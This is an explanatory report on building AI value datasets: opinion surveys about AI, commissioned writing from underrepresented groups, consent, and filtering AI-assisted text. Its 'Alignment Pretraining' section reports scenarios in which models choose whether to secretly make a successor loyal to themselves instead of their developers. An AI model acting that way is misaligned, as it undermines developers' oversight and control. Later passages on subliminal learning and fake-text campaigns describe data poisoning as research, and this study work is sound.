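Since November 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest wave, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down the answers by age. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

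| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Summer 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The cutoff falls just before the largest change in the series. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, opinion was nearly the same as a year earlier, but within eight months concern had risen by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Because concern rose so quickly at every age, the change is a period effect. The 2021 question had a longer introduction about programs that learn human tasks, but the 2021 and 2022 results are so close that the different wording probably mattered little.

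Since 2023 the national figure has barely moved, but concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The margin of error is wider for each age group than for the whole sample, so some of the smaller changes may be noise, but these two are too large for that. A dataset last updated in 2023 would still have the right national average but would misrepresent both age groups. Over the whole period, the share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 9%.

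Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were unsure. About half of adults used chatbots, 10% had used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), but 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Younger adults were therefore both more likely to use ChatGPT and more pessimistic about AI, though the users and the pessimists were not necessarily the same people.

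### Differences between countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares the answers of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, surveyed in spring 2025, with Americans' answers to the same question. Half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, against 16% of South Koreans and 34% of people in the median country. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) gives a median of 37% across 37 countries a year later. The two medians don't show a trend because they cover different sets of countries. Among countries surveyed both times, concern rose by 9 points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia.

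Concern about AI has also spread to young people outside the United States. The share of Swedes under 35 who were mainly concerned rose from 24% to 45% in a year, passing the share among those aged 50 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), which covers 42,151 adults outside the United States. But in 15 countries, older people were still more likely than younger people to be mainly concerned.

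High- and middle-income countries differ more over AI's effect on jobs than in their general concern about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026). In the median high-income country, 55% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years and 22% were unsure. In the median middle-income country, the figures were 36% and 34%. Many people in poorer countries have no opinion about AI. The median share who had heard nothing at all about it was 28% in middle-income countries and 9% in high-income ones. In Pew's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI, and how is awareness changing?* (2026), the share who had heard a lot was 4% in Bangladesh and 53% in Singapore. A dataset of Bangladeshi opinion on AI drawn from web text would contain the views of a small, educated minority and would not show that everyone else is unfamiliar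 with AI.

People who have heard a lot about AI also view it differently from others in their country. In Germany, 26% of them were mainly concerned about it, compared with 41% of everyone else. Yet in about half the countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely to expect job losses, partly because those who had heard less more often answered "not sure".

The wording of a poll question can change how positive people appear to be about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In Pew's survey, also of 37 countries, Israel was the only one where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Pew offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and a median of 41% chose it. Many of these people could plausibly call their feelings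 positive in another poll. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likewise finds excitement and nervousness nearly equal across 32 countries, often in the same people. Builders who store survey answers as value data should therefore also store the exact question and the available answers.

### Sentience, companionship and trust

Pew mostly asks about AI as a tool. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asks whether AI systems might have minds. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first AIMS survey, which questioned 1,232 American adults a year before ChatGPT was released. The institute repeated the survey in 2023 and again in late 2024, when it questioned 1,099 adults.

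Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The rise over three years is about twice the margin of error for such a difference, but either step alone could be due to chance. The figures count people who "somewhat agree" and leave out those with no opinion, so they overstate the share of all adults who want a ban. In 2024, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure.

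Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that between 2021 and 2023 Americans came to expect more harm from AI, see it as having more of a mind and show more moral concern for it. People can hold these views and also support a ban, since someone who thinks a machine could suffer has a reason not to build it.

In the 2024 wave, Pauketat's team also tested whether a cheaper sample would give the same answers. They put the questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, using its "representative sample" option. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, against 29% in the main sample. The Prolific participants showed less moral concern for AI and perceived less threat from it, and 57% supported the ban. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. Education, politics and experience with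 AI did not explain the gap, so reweighting by them would not have fixed it. For moral concern, about 96% of the gap came from factors outside the statistical model. People with more exposure to AI also tended to show more concern, which should have raised the Prolific sample's level of concern.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs the Global Dialogues, in which people around the world answer questions about AI through an online interface that itself uses AI. Its *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Of the respondents, 54% considered AI companions acceptable for lonely people, 17% considered AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would consider one themselves. But 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI. On agents, the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that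 nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable.

The project's claim that its sample represents the world is hard to accept. It found that 67% of people used AI for emotional support at least monthly, while Pew found that 10% of American adults had ever done so. Differences between countries might explain part of the gap, but an online interface also excludes the quarter of humanity that is offline and probably attracts people who like such tools. The results are better evidence about AI users than about everyone. The subject also changes between rounds, so the results are a poor record of trends. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries discussed how to share the wealth that AI creates.

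### Removing writing about AI from pretraining

A developer may also want to remove writing about AI because a model might imitate the machines it reads about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of longer, better documents. The web text came from DCLM, which draws on Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2022, so nearly all its writing about AI predates chatbots.

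For one model, the team filtered the data with a blocklist that targeted discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of the remaining data. That share seems too large for pages that are really about AI, so the list probably also caught many that mentioned it in passing. For two other models, the team kept all the data and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well.

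Each model then played an AI assistant and chose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant could make its successor loyal to its developers or, secretly, to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The added documents described situations like those in the first group of scenarios but not those in the second.

| Training data | Scenarios like the added documents | Other scenarios |
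|---|---|---|
| All web text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a mild overall preference for the good action. Removing the AI discourse helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Bad examples made little difference, and none in unfamiliar scenarios. The effects shrank but lasted through the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model given bad examples throughout its training ended up choosing the bad action less often than the ordinary one, although adding bad examples only near the end caused a lasting increase.

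The models were small and English-only, each version was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent. Tice and colleagues also did not test whether the filtered model still knew what people fear or hope from AI, and it would presumably know less. Adding good examples worked about equally well with and without the filter, so the study gives a developer no strong reason to delete the public's complaints. But language models wrote the good examples, so a developer who admits only human writing would have to pay people to produce them. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors can use any technique for shaping a model's values, including this one.

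### Whether recent opinions about AI are people's own

Chatbots can influence opinions on any subject, but when the subject is AI, the companies that tune them have a direct stake in the answers. Experiments have shown that co-writing with a slanted assistant shifts users' attitudes. In the Global Dialogues, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8% said they felt less certain.

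Beliefs about machine minds are especially open to influence from chatbots. In the same dialogues, 36% of participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Agnew, the project's research director, lists statements that participants endorsed about what gave them this impression, and thirty-nine agreed with "When he says he understands human feelings". A developer decides whether its chatbot says such things, so the 36% partly reflects product design. Distrust of the companies may not protect people much, since 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

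Leaving out all recent opinion on AI would keep models from learning the industry's views as the public's, if chatbots and corporate publicity have shaped what people write. But it would also put concern among Americans at about 38% instead of 52%, and would show young people as the least worried group when most of them are now mainly concerned. It would favour the companies too, because the opinions left in the dataset would date from before people had used their products.

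The opposite view is that people normally form opinions about a thing by experiencing it. Drivers' views on cars come partly from driving and partly from advertisements, and nobody discards them. The trend gives this view some support. If using chatbots mainly made people like AI, excitement should not have halved in the United States as use spread, and concern should not have grown fastest among the young. That isn't proof, because young people also see news coverage, and company messaging can raise concern as well as calm it, since some AI executives warn about their own technology.

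A compromise is to take opinions about AI from surveys and use recent web text only for other purposes. Pew's 2025 interviewers spoke to people face to face in ten countries and by telephone in 13, so chatbots are unlikely to have written the answers. But chatbots may already have influenced the respondents, and the survey reduces people's reasons to a choice of three options.

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could recruit several thousand adults who don't use chatbots and randomly assign them to use one company's chatbot, use another's, or carry on as before. After six months, all would answer the AIMS and Pew questions. If each chatbot group moved towards the positions its own chatbot expresses, the case for excluding recent opinion would be much stronger. If both chatbot groups moved the same way, whatever their chatbots said, experience would be the more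 likely cause. With 1,500 people in each group, the experiment would probably detect a difference of about four percentage points in the share who think sentient AI exists.

A second test needs only existing data. A developer could take web pages about AI from one month, separate the human-written pages from the machine-written ones with a detector tested for that purpose, and compare the opinions in each set with a survey from the same month. If the human-written pages match the survey much better, filtering recent text is worthwhile. If neither set matches it well, the developer should use surveys to estimate how common each view is and use the human-written pages only as a source of people's arguments.

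The experiment will get harder to run. The share of American adults who had not used a chatbot fell from about two thirds in 2024 to about half by February 2026, and those who still haven't used one may differ from everyone else.

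## Commissioning new writing from people the data misses

A survey can show how many people hold an opinion, but a model also needs examples of how they argue for it in their own language. If a cutoff or filter has removed those examples, a developer can commission new ones from selected people, usually for pay. The developer can also record facts that web pages rarely give, such as each author's age and first language.

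### Choosing the gap

The developer first turns a finding from the audit into a description specific enough to recruit for. For example, "Hausa speakers over 50 outside the cities, on disputes within families" gives a group, a language and an issue, while "Africans" is too broad.

A country is often too broad a category as well. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed 15,000 adults in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States everyday chatbot requests, each with four possible replies. Some replies reflected traditional and religious values, others secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the spread was similar in all five, so adding more Indians to a dataset might add few new opinions on such requests. But the Indian sample may explain part of the similarity. Half its members preferred to read the replies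 in English, which only about one Indian in ten speaks, so the survey probably missed many of the Indians least like Americans.

### Recruiting through local organisations

Online panels are the easiest place to find contributors, but they over-represent people who are online and well educated. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants rated replies from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. Outside Britain and the United States, most of Prolific's workers are in Europe and North America, so the team set quotas to recruit similar numbers from each world region. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. It contained only English speakers, and 84% of them had already used a language model, directly or inside another product.

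Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025), in *PRIMEX*, had similar trouble within one country. A research firm recruited 858 Americans and balanced the sample by age and region, but the sample had too many women and graduates and too few Hispanic people. Each respondent stands in for about 300,000 American adults.

Farmers' cooperatives, clinics, congregations and adult literacy classes can reach people who would never join a panel, and their members may trust a familiar organisation more than a foreign company. The developer should pay these organisations for this work and use several in each place, because whoever runs one will tend to invite friends and reliable members.

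Volunteer networks have reached many languages that panels do not. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes the Aya project, run by the Canadian company Cohere. In eight months, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and volunteers organised by "language ambassadors" wrote or corrected 204,114 pairs of requests and replies in 65 languages. At first they needed an account with the chat service Discord, which few people use in some countries, so the organisers added Google accounts. Even so, more than two thirds of those who gave their age were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out, and the Armenian ambassador had to leave because of a conflict.

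Speakers without academic training help build data for their own languages through Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages. In 2020 its members published translation data and systems for more than 30 languages. They have since labelled the names of people and places in news articles. These labels help software process the languages but provide little evidence of what people think is fair.

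### How many people to ask

If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people answers "yes", the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. For a sample of 400 people, it is then 4.9 points, so a result of 50% means the true figure is probably between 45% and 55%. Population size hardly matters, so a sample of 400 is as informative about two million Fongbe speakers as about 80 million Hausa speakers.

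With 400 people in each group, ten groups need 4,000 people. If the developer also wants separate results for men and women in three age bands, that makes 60 groups and 24,000 people. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people in each group. Comparisons between groups are less precise than results for a single group, with a margin of about 7 points for the difference between two groups of 400.

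Extra questions mostly take more of each person's time, since the same people can answer several. Koncel-Kedziorski's respondents answered 30 questions on public issues, explained nine of their answers in writing and completed a short test of their general outlook in a session planned to last 30 minutes. If each person has time for 20 questions and the developer has 60, each person can answer only a third of them, and the ten groups need 12,000 people instead of 4,000. More questions also produce more chance findings. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so 20 questions give 900 comparisons. Even if the groups agreed on everything, about 45 of these comparisons would appear to show a real difference.

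Paying 4,000 people $10 an hour for half an hour each would cost $20,000. Recruiters, reviewers and translators would probably cost more than that. For comparison, Kirk's 1,500 participants took 70 minutes on average at £9 an hour, which comes to about £15,750 before any fees to Prolific.

The 5-point margin assumes random selection, but people from the same cooperative often think alike. If *m* people come from each organisation and *r* is the correlation between members' answers, a sample of *n* is only as precise as a random sample of *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With 20 people from each of 20 organisations and a correlation of 0.05, the 400 respondents are equivalent to about 205 random ones, and the margin rises to 6.8 points. Taking ten people from each of 40 organisations would reduce it to 5.9. These margins don't account for differences between people who agree to take part and people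 who refuse.

Small samples can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 participants, with each panel choosing one chatbot for everyone. The smaller panels were more likely to choose a chatbot that people rated lower on average. Panels of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but worse for people who were not white.

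### Writing, speech or ratings

Rating replies is quick, and people who find writing hard can do it. But raters can only choose among the replies on offer. Zhang and colleagues imagine a grieving user who wants a reply that draws on faith. If every candidate reply is secular, the user cannot express that wish through a rating. When the team drew four replies from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. Asking one model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

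The more diverse replies also changed what models learned. Zhang's team trained Meta's Llama models on requests from Kirk's dataset, with GPT-4o choosing the replies that best fitted a particular value. Models trained on ordinary replies beat the originals on that value about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on diverse replies won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a neglected preference, but not how much it would learn from real people's ratings.

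Meta then used the diverse replies to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and 44% include the rater's explanation of the choice. Those explanations matter for value data because language models wrote all the replies.

Writing lets people state their reasons directly. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues found that a model could predict a person's other opinions better when it also had that person's written explanations. But instructions can lead people to write in a voice that isn't their own. When Aya's volunteers were unsure how formal to be, the organisers asked them to imagine the voice they would expect from a chatbot. That was sensible for training an assistant, but it makes the replies weaker evidence of how the volunteers would talk to a neighbour.

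Recording speech reaches people who cannot read or who rarely write their first language. The African Next Voices project recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) describes the recordings as conversations. According to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*, they cover farming, health and education, and the Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million, or about $240 per recorded hour. Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), who worked on the project, also mention money from Meta, which this figure leaves out. At $240 an hour, recording 15 minutes from each of 4,000 people would cost about $240,000, twelve times the payments for the half-hour survey.

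Many speech collections don't record the speakers' own opinions. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) lists 1,183 checked hours of Kinyarwanda from Common Voice, a project in which volunteers mostly read sentences aloud, and notes that some smaller collections in Kikuyu and Dholuo consist of Bible readings. A model that learns from text also can't use untranscribed speech. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages, with transcripts for about 1,250 of those hours. By March 2026, the collection covered 27 languages, according to *WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026).

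### Having native speakers write the prompts

Translating an English list of questions is cheap, but it introduces errors. One English test asked which of "bleak" and "weary" is a species of fish. The answer is "bleak", but an automatic Spanish translation gave the choices as "discouraged" and "tired", and a professional editor had to restore the name of the fish.

Even a perfect translation keeps the original author's subjects. Zhang's team had to drop a question about the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from the other countries' surveys. A translated questionnaire about care homes won't include a question for a Hausa farmer about who should inherit the land. Aya's volunteers added subjects that outsiders would have missed, such as Sathakams, a kind of Telugu verse that Indian pupils learn at school.

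For value data, the developer can ask the first contributors what people in their family or village last disagreed about, and use their answers as questions for the rest. A few questions should be the same for every group so the groups can be compared. Contributors should also be free to mix languages. Aya kept each language separate, which made the text easier to sort but left out the way many multilingual people talk.

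### Agreeing pay, consent and ownership

Unpaid projects attract people who can spare the time and care about the cause. Aya's volunteers earned points on a public leaderboard. The organisers also sent thank-you gifts to the most committed, although posting one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

Meta paid Community Alignment's raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Paying graduates more makes sense when a task needs expertise, but their preferences are no better evidence of what people value than anyone else's.

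Karya, an Indian company founded in 2018, pays people in rural areas to record speech and label images through a phone app. In *From co-generated data to generative AI* (2024), Massey, Simperl and colleagues report that it pays at least $5 an hour, more than 20 times India's minimum wage. Karya also promises workers a share when it resells a dataset they helped make. But Massey and colleagues conclude that Karya, not the workers, probably holds the copyright, and the contracts are not public. Some clients also buy exclusive rights, which presumably prevents resale.

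Consent should cover the uses the contributor can foresee and let them withdraw. Koncel-Kedziorski's respondents could skip any question, read their answers at the end and have all their data removed. A developer should offer contributors the same options before training starts and tell them that deleting a text later will not remove its influence from a finished model.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can keep control of its recordings. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori for it in ten days, and it used the recordings to build speech recognition. Under its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, the broadcaster looks after the recordings but does not own them. It shares them only with organisations that respect Māori values and pass the benefits back to Māori people. Cohere, by contrast, released Aya under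 a licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially. Open release helps small developers, but contributors can no longer stop uses they dislike.

### Reviewing without correcting people's opinions

Reviewers should check that a contribution is in the right language, answers the question and comes from the person who signed it. They should not mark down an opinion because it is unpopular.

For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 messages in the voices of people with few choices, such as an Afghan girl who watches her twin brother leave for school. They based each message on a situation documented by the UN or human rights organisations, but warn that documented facts alone do not give a message an authentic voice. Fifty-seven people with recent experience of 37 countries therefore checked 200 of the messages. These reviewers first guessed who was writing, then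 learned the intended situation and judged whether such a person would write that way. They recognised the situation in 189 cases.

This review is a good check for stereotypes, but the team recruited the reviewers through university groups for international students. A student from Lahore may recognise a message from a child in debt bondage at a brick kiln, but might not write what the child would write. The messages work better as a test of models than as evidence of what people in such situations value. Having language models write the messages did not work either, because the models spelled out the person's difficulty, made it impossible to guess, or described it as an outsider would.

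Paid contributors may write what they think the payer wants to read. A farmer who knows that an American AI company is paying may be polite about the company, about America and about AI. The developer can measure this by having a random half of contributors answer in a sealed envelope and the other half speak to the organiser. A large difference between the two groups suggests that people are adjusting their answers. Paying by the session instead of by the text removes the temptation to write a lot quickly.

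Some contributors will also have a chatbot write for them. In a small test in 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had used a language model to write summaries. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from doing so, but such a request is hard to enforce when people work on their own computers. Supervised sessions at a partner's office mostly solve the problem, but people may be more guarded when someone is in the room.

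### Publishing what is still missing

A commissioned dataset needs to document who is missing from it and report how many authors, as well as texts, it has from each group. Aya's makers admit that one or two people may have written most of the text in some languages, and that French replies might cover the food and songs of France but not those of Québec, Togo or Senegal. The table lists what each collection holds and who is missing or poorly covered.

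| Collection | Contributors | What they supplied | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 2,997 registered volunteers, 119 countries | 204,114 request-reply pairs | Few authors in some languages; mostly young men |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 8,011 rated conversations | Non-English speakers; few non-Western or less educated people |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people, five countries | 233,319 comparisons | Every other country; only 2,215 people in the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
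| PrimeX | 858 Americans | Survey answers, nine explanations each | Too few men, Hispanic people and non-graduates |

The developer should also record whom the project tried and failed to recruit, and which languages a model then left out. Aya's volunteers wrote so much Wolof, a language of Senegal, that the organisers added it to their list of languages. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the team had to leave Wolof out of training, and used about 199,500 of the pairs, in 64 languages.

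### Taking existing text instead

Instead of commissioning new writing, a developer could use what missing groups have already written, such as posts on a migrants' forum. People didn't write those posts to please a payer, and the posts show which questions they raise without prompting. There are also far more such posts than commissioned pieces. If a developer commissions 500 words each from 400 people, it gets 200,000 words, about as much as two novels. That is enough to help tune or test a model, but it would be a tiny share of the text for its initial training.

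Critics call this extraction because a company takes a community's words, builds a product from them and keeps the profit. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech model released in 2022, partly on Māori audio, and Te Hiku's staff objected publicly. The usual reply is that people benefit when a model understands their language and that leaving them out harms them too. This reply is weaker when the community has no say in the product or cannot afford it. Commissioning doesn't fully answer the objection either. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people who give feedback on models do not usually share in the profits, and Massey and colleagues call much paid data work extractive.

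One objection is that people who posted on a forum in 2015 agreed to be read by other members, not to train a commercial model. Developers reply that the posts were public and that nobody could contact millions of authors. They can add that a strict consent rule would remove more text by people who have died, changed their address or lost access to their accounts, which might widen the coverage gap. This argument is reasonable for old newspapers but weak for a support group whose members could suffer if a model repeated their stories. For such groups, a developer can have the moderators ask members for consent, then use only the posts of those who agree.

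An organisation asked to consent for a whole community may not speak for everyone in it. A council of elders, for example, might refuse to release what young women have written about marriage. The developer can also ask each woman, but her agreement helps only if she can contribute without going through the council. In a small language community, the council may control the only way to reach her.

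## Deciding which doubtful text to keep

Commissioned writing will fill only some of the gaps, because it is expensive and some people cannot safely take part. For the remaining gaps, a developer usually has text of uncertain origin, such as posts that an AI detector flagged, posts written with a chatbot's help, and posts by people who refused an identity check. Keeping this text may add AI-generated opinions to the data, but deleting it may leave a whole group out of the data.

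### Comparing the two errors

Suppose a group makes up a share *e* of the target and its average answer differs from everyone else's by *d*. By the coverage-bias formula, leaving the group out gives an error of *e* × *d*. If the developer keeps the group's text but AI help has shifted its answers by *s*, the error is *e* × *s*. Keeping the text gives a better average whenever *s* is smaller than *d*. The group's size affects how much the choice matters but not which option is better.

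Suppose a group makes up 40% of the target population, and 30% of its members approve of a policy, compared with 60% of everyone else. Overall approval is then 48%. If this group writes everything with a chatbot's help and nobody else does, a developer who rejects AI-assisted text would estimate approval at 60%. If AI help shifts the group's answers 10 points towards the majority, to 40% approval, keeping its texts gives an estimate of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%, which reduces the error from 12 points to 4.

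The break-even shift is 30 points, because the group's texts then show the same 60% approval as everyone else's and adding them doesn't change the estimate. With a larger shift, keeping the texts makes the estimate worse. A 45-point shift would make the group look 75% in favour and raise the estimate to 66%.

Whether to keep the text also depends on the question it addresses. If the group differs from the majority by only 2 points on whether parents should read to their children, the same 10-point shift means that keeping the text causes five times as much error as deleting it. In the study of British writers by Röttger's team, AI help changed how readers saw the writers by about 5 to 10 points on 100-point scales. With shifts of that size, AI-assisted text is useful where groups disagree strongly and harmful where they nearly agree.

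Survey researchers face a similar choice when they add a second way to respond, such as a web form, because it may reach more people but also change their answers. Tourangeau's *Mixing Modes* lists better coverage and smaller measurement errors among the common reasons for combining methods.

### When the rule fails

The developer often doesn't know *s* or *d*, but can estimate both by asking 200 members of the group for their position before they write, then comparing each answer with the finished text. Suppose 15% of the texts wrongly show approval and 5% wrongly show disapproval. The measured shift is 10 points, with a margin of error of 6, which is well below 30. But this estimate covers only one question.

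A slant in training text on one subject can also affect what a model says about others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on right-leaning or left-leaning text about economics. The right-leaning versions also played down racial discrimination, and the left-leaning ones gave answers open to political violence. In a 2025 experiment, a model instructed to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists sometimes came to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on to the model. If so, ordinary training may carry less risk, but checking the text's stated opinions may miss some problems when a developer tunes a model with LoRA.

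AI help may also shrink disagreement without moving the average. Suppose half of a group rate an idea 20 out of 100 and half rate it 80. If AI help changes these ratings to 45 and 55, the average is still 50 and *s* is zero, so the rule favours keeping the text. A model trained on it would learn that the group hardly disagrees. *Probable but Not Valid* cites research in which machine-generated survey answers matched human averages but varied too little, and *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that such answers varied much less within social groups than real people's did.

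Answers written by a language model can shift a survey's average as well as make its wording more uniform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a survey about drones in which 29.6% of human respondents wanted operators to delete their data, compared with 11.1% of answers written by a language model. The machine answers were also worded more alike. They are a worst case because no person's opinion guided them.

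*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) concludes that models exaggerate differences between groups, which seems to contradict the finding that they flatten groups. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% in models' simulated answers. That share would also rise if members of each group became more alike. For example, if two equally large groups have average ratings of 45 and 55 and a standard deviation of 15 within each, group membership explains 25/(25 + 225), or 10%, of the variation. If the standard deviation within each group falls to 4 and the averages stay the same, the share becomes 25/(25 + 16), or 61%. A developer should therefore compare the spread of answers within each group as well as the averages.

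Chatbots may also have influenced the text that passes the strict filter. Suppose they have lowered apparent approval by 10 points in everyone's writing, including text that the filter accepts as human. The strict filter then gives 50% and keeping everything gives 38%. The strict result is closer to the true 48% only because its two errors mostly cancel, so matching a survey on one question doesn't prove that the strict text is free of chatbot influence.

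Finally, if a developer accepts doubtful text, someone can add large amounts of fake text to it. Suppose the developer has 6,000 strict texts and 4,000 doubtful ones, and a campaign adds 10,000 fake texts in favour of the policy. A simple average of all the texts then raises estimated support for the policy from 52% to 76%. If the developer fixes the doubtful text's weight at 40%, the estimate rises to 69%, and no number of fake texts can push it above 76%.

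A small amount of text may be enough to influence a model, as Tice and colleagues showed by adding stories of good AI to their training data. Adding the stories only during the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit, so a developer should check late additions most carefully. But the team wrote about 2,800 documents for each test scenario, which is more precise targeting than most spammers could manage, and its stories of bad AI had much less effect.

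### What experiments on mixed text measured

Most experiments on mixing human and machine text measure fluency or knowledge. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models avoided collapse if developers kept the original data and added machine text to it. Quality declined slowly when each new model trained on a fixed-size sample of the growing dataset. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that models' accuracy rose steadily as they trained on more machine-written documents, provided the documents varied enough. These results are good reasons to use machine text for teaching facts, but they don't show what happens to minority opinions.

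Variety of wording is a closer but still imperfect guide. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reported diversity scores of 89.15 for human-written tuning data and 79.60 for machine-written data. Two people can express the same opinion in very different words, so the gap doesn't measure how many opinions the machine text lost. Schaeffer and colleagues expect mixed training to avoid catastrophe but to lose rare data, and say nobody knows how much will be lost or how fast.

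Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured gender bias, which is nearer to values. They gave a small model the first 30 tokens of 27,752 professional biographies and had it write the rest, about half of the text. They trained the model on the results and repeated the process for five rounds. After each round, they had the model choose between two professions for real biographies. A score for how unequally it did this for men and women rose from 13.18 to 19.38, while perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55. The gap widened in the stereotypical direction for several professions, including nurses and professors.

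Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. Their perplexity figures are weak support for this, because they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and machine text is easy to predict. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 42% to 32% over the five rounds, which a developer would notice. The first round is better evidence, since the knowledge score barely moved while the bias score rose to 15.84. The result also depended on how the model generated text. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the bias score rose to 18.82 and then fell back to 13.45. Training on the human biographies had already raised the score from 10.32 to 13.18, so human text can strengthen stereotypes too.

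The evidence is more direct for political text. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) compares the same model before and after adapting it to matched political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. It reports that the original and Wikipedia versions more readily adopted the positions of left-wing users in debates, while the Grokipedia version favoured users on the right, especially the radical right. The experiment shows that the source of political text matters. It doesn't show that machine text always moves opinion to the right, because the two encyclopedias also differ in their sources and editorial choices.

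According to a theoretical analysis in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on machine text loses diversity if the text is selected for one narrow preference, but keeps a stable mixture if it is selected for several. A developer who lets one group of reviewers choose which AI-assisted posts to keep could therefore narrow the data even if each post is harmless.

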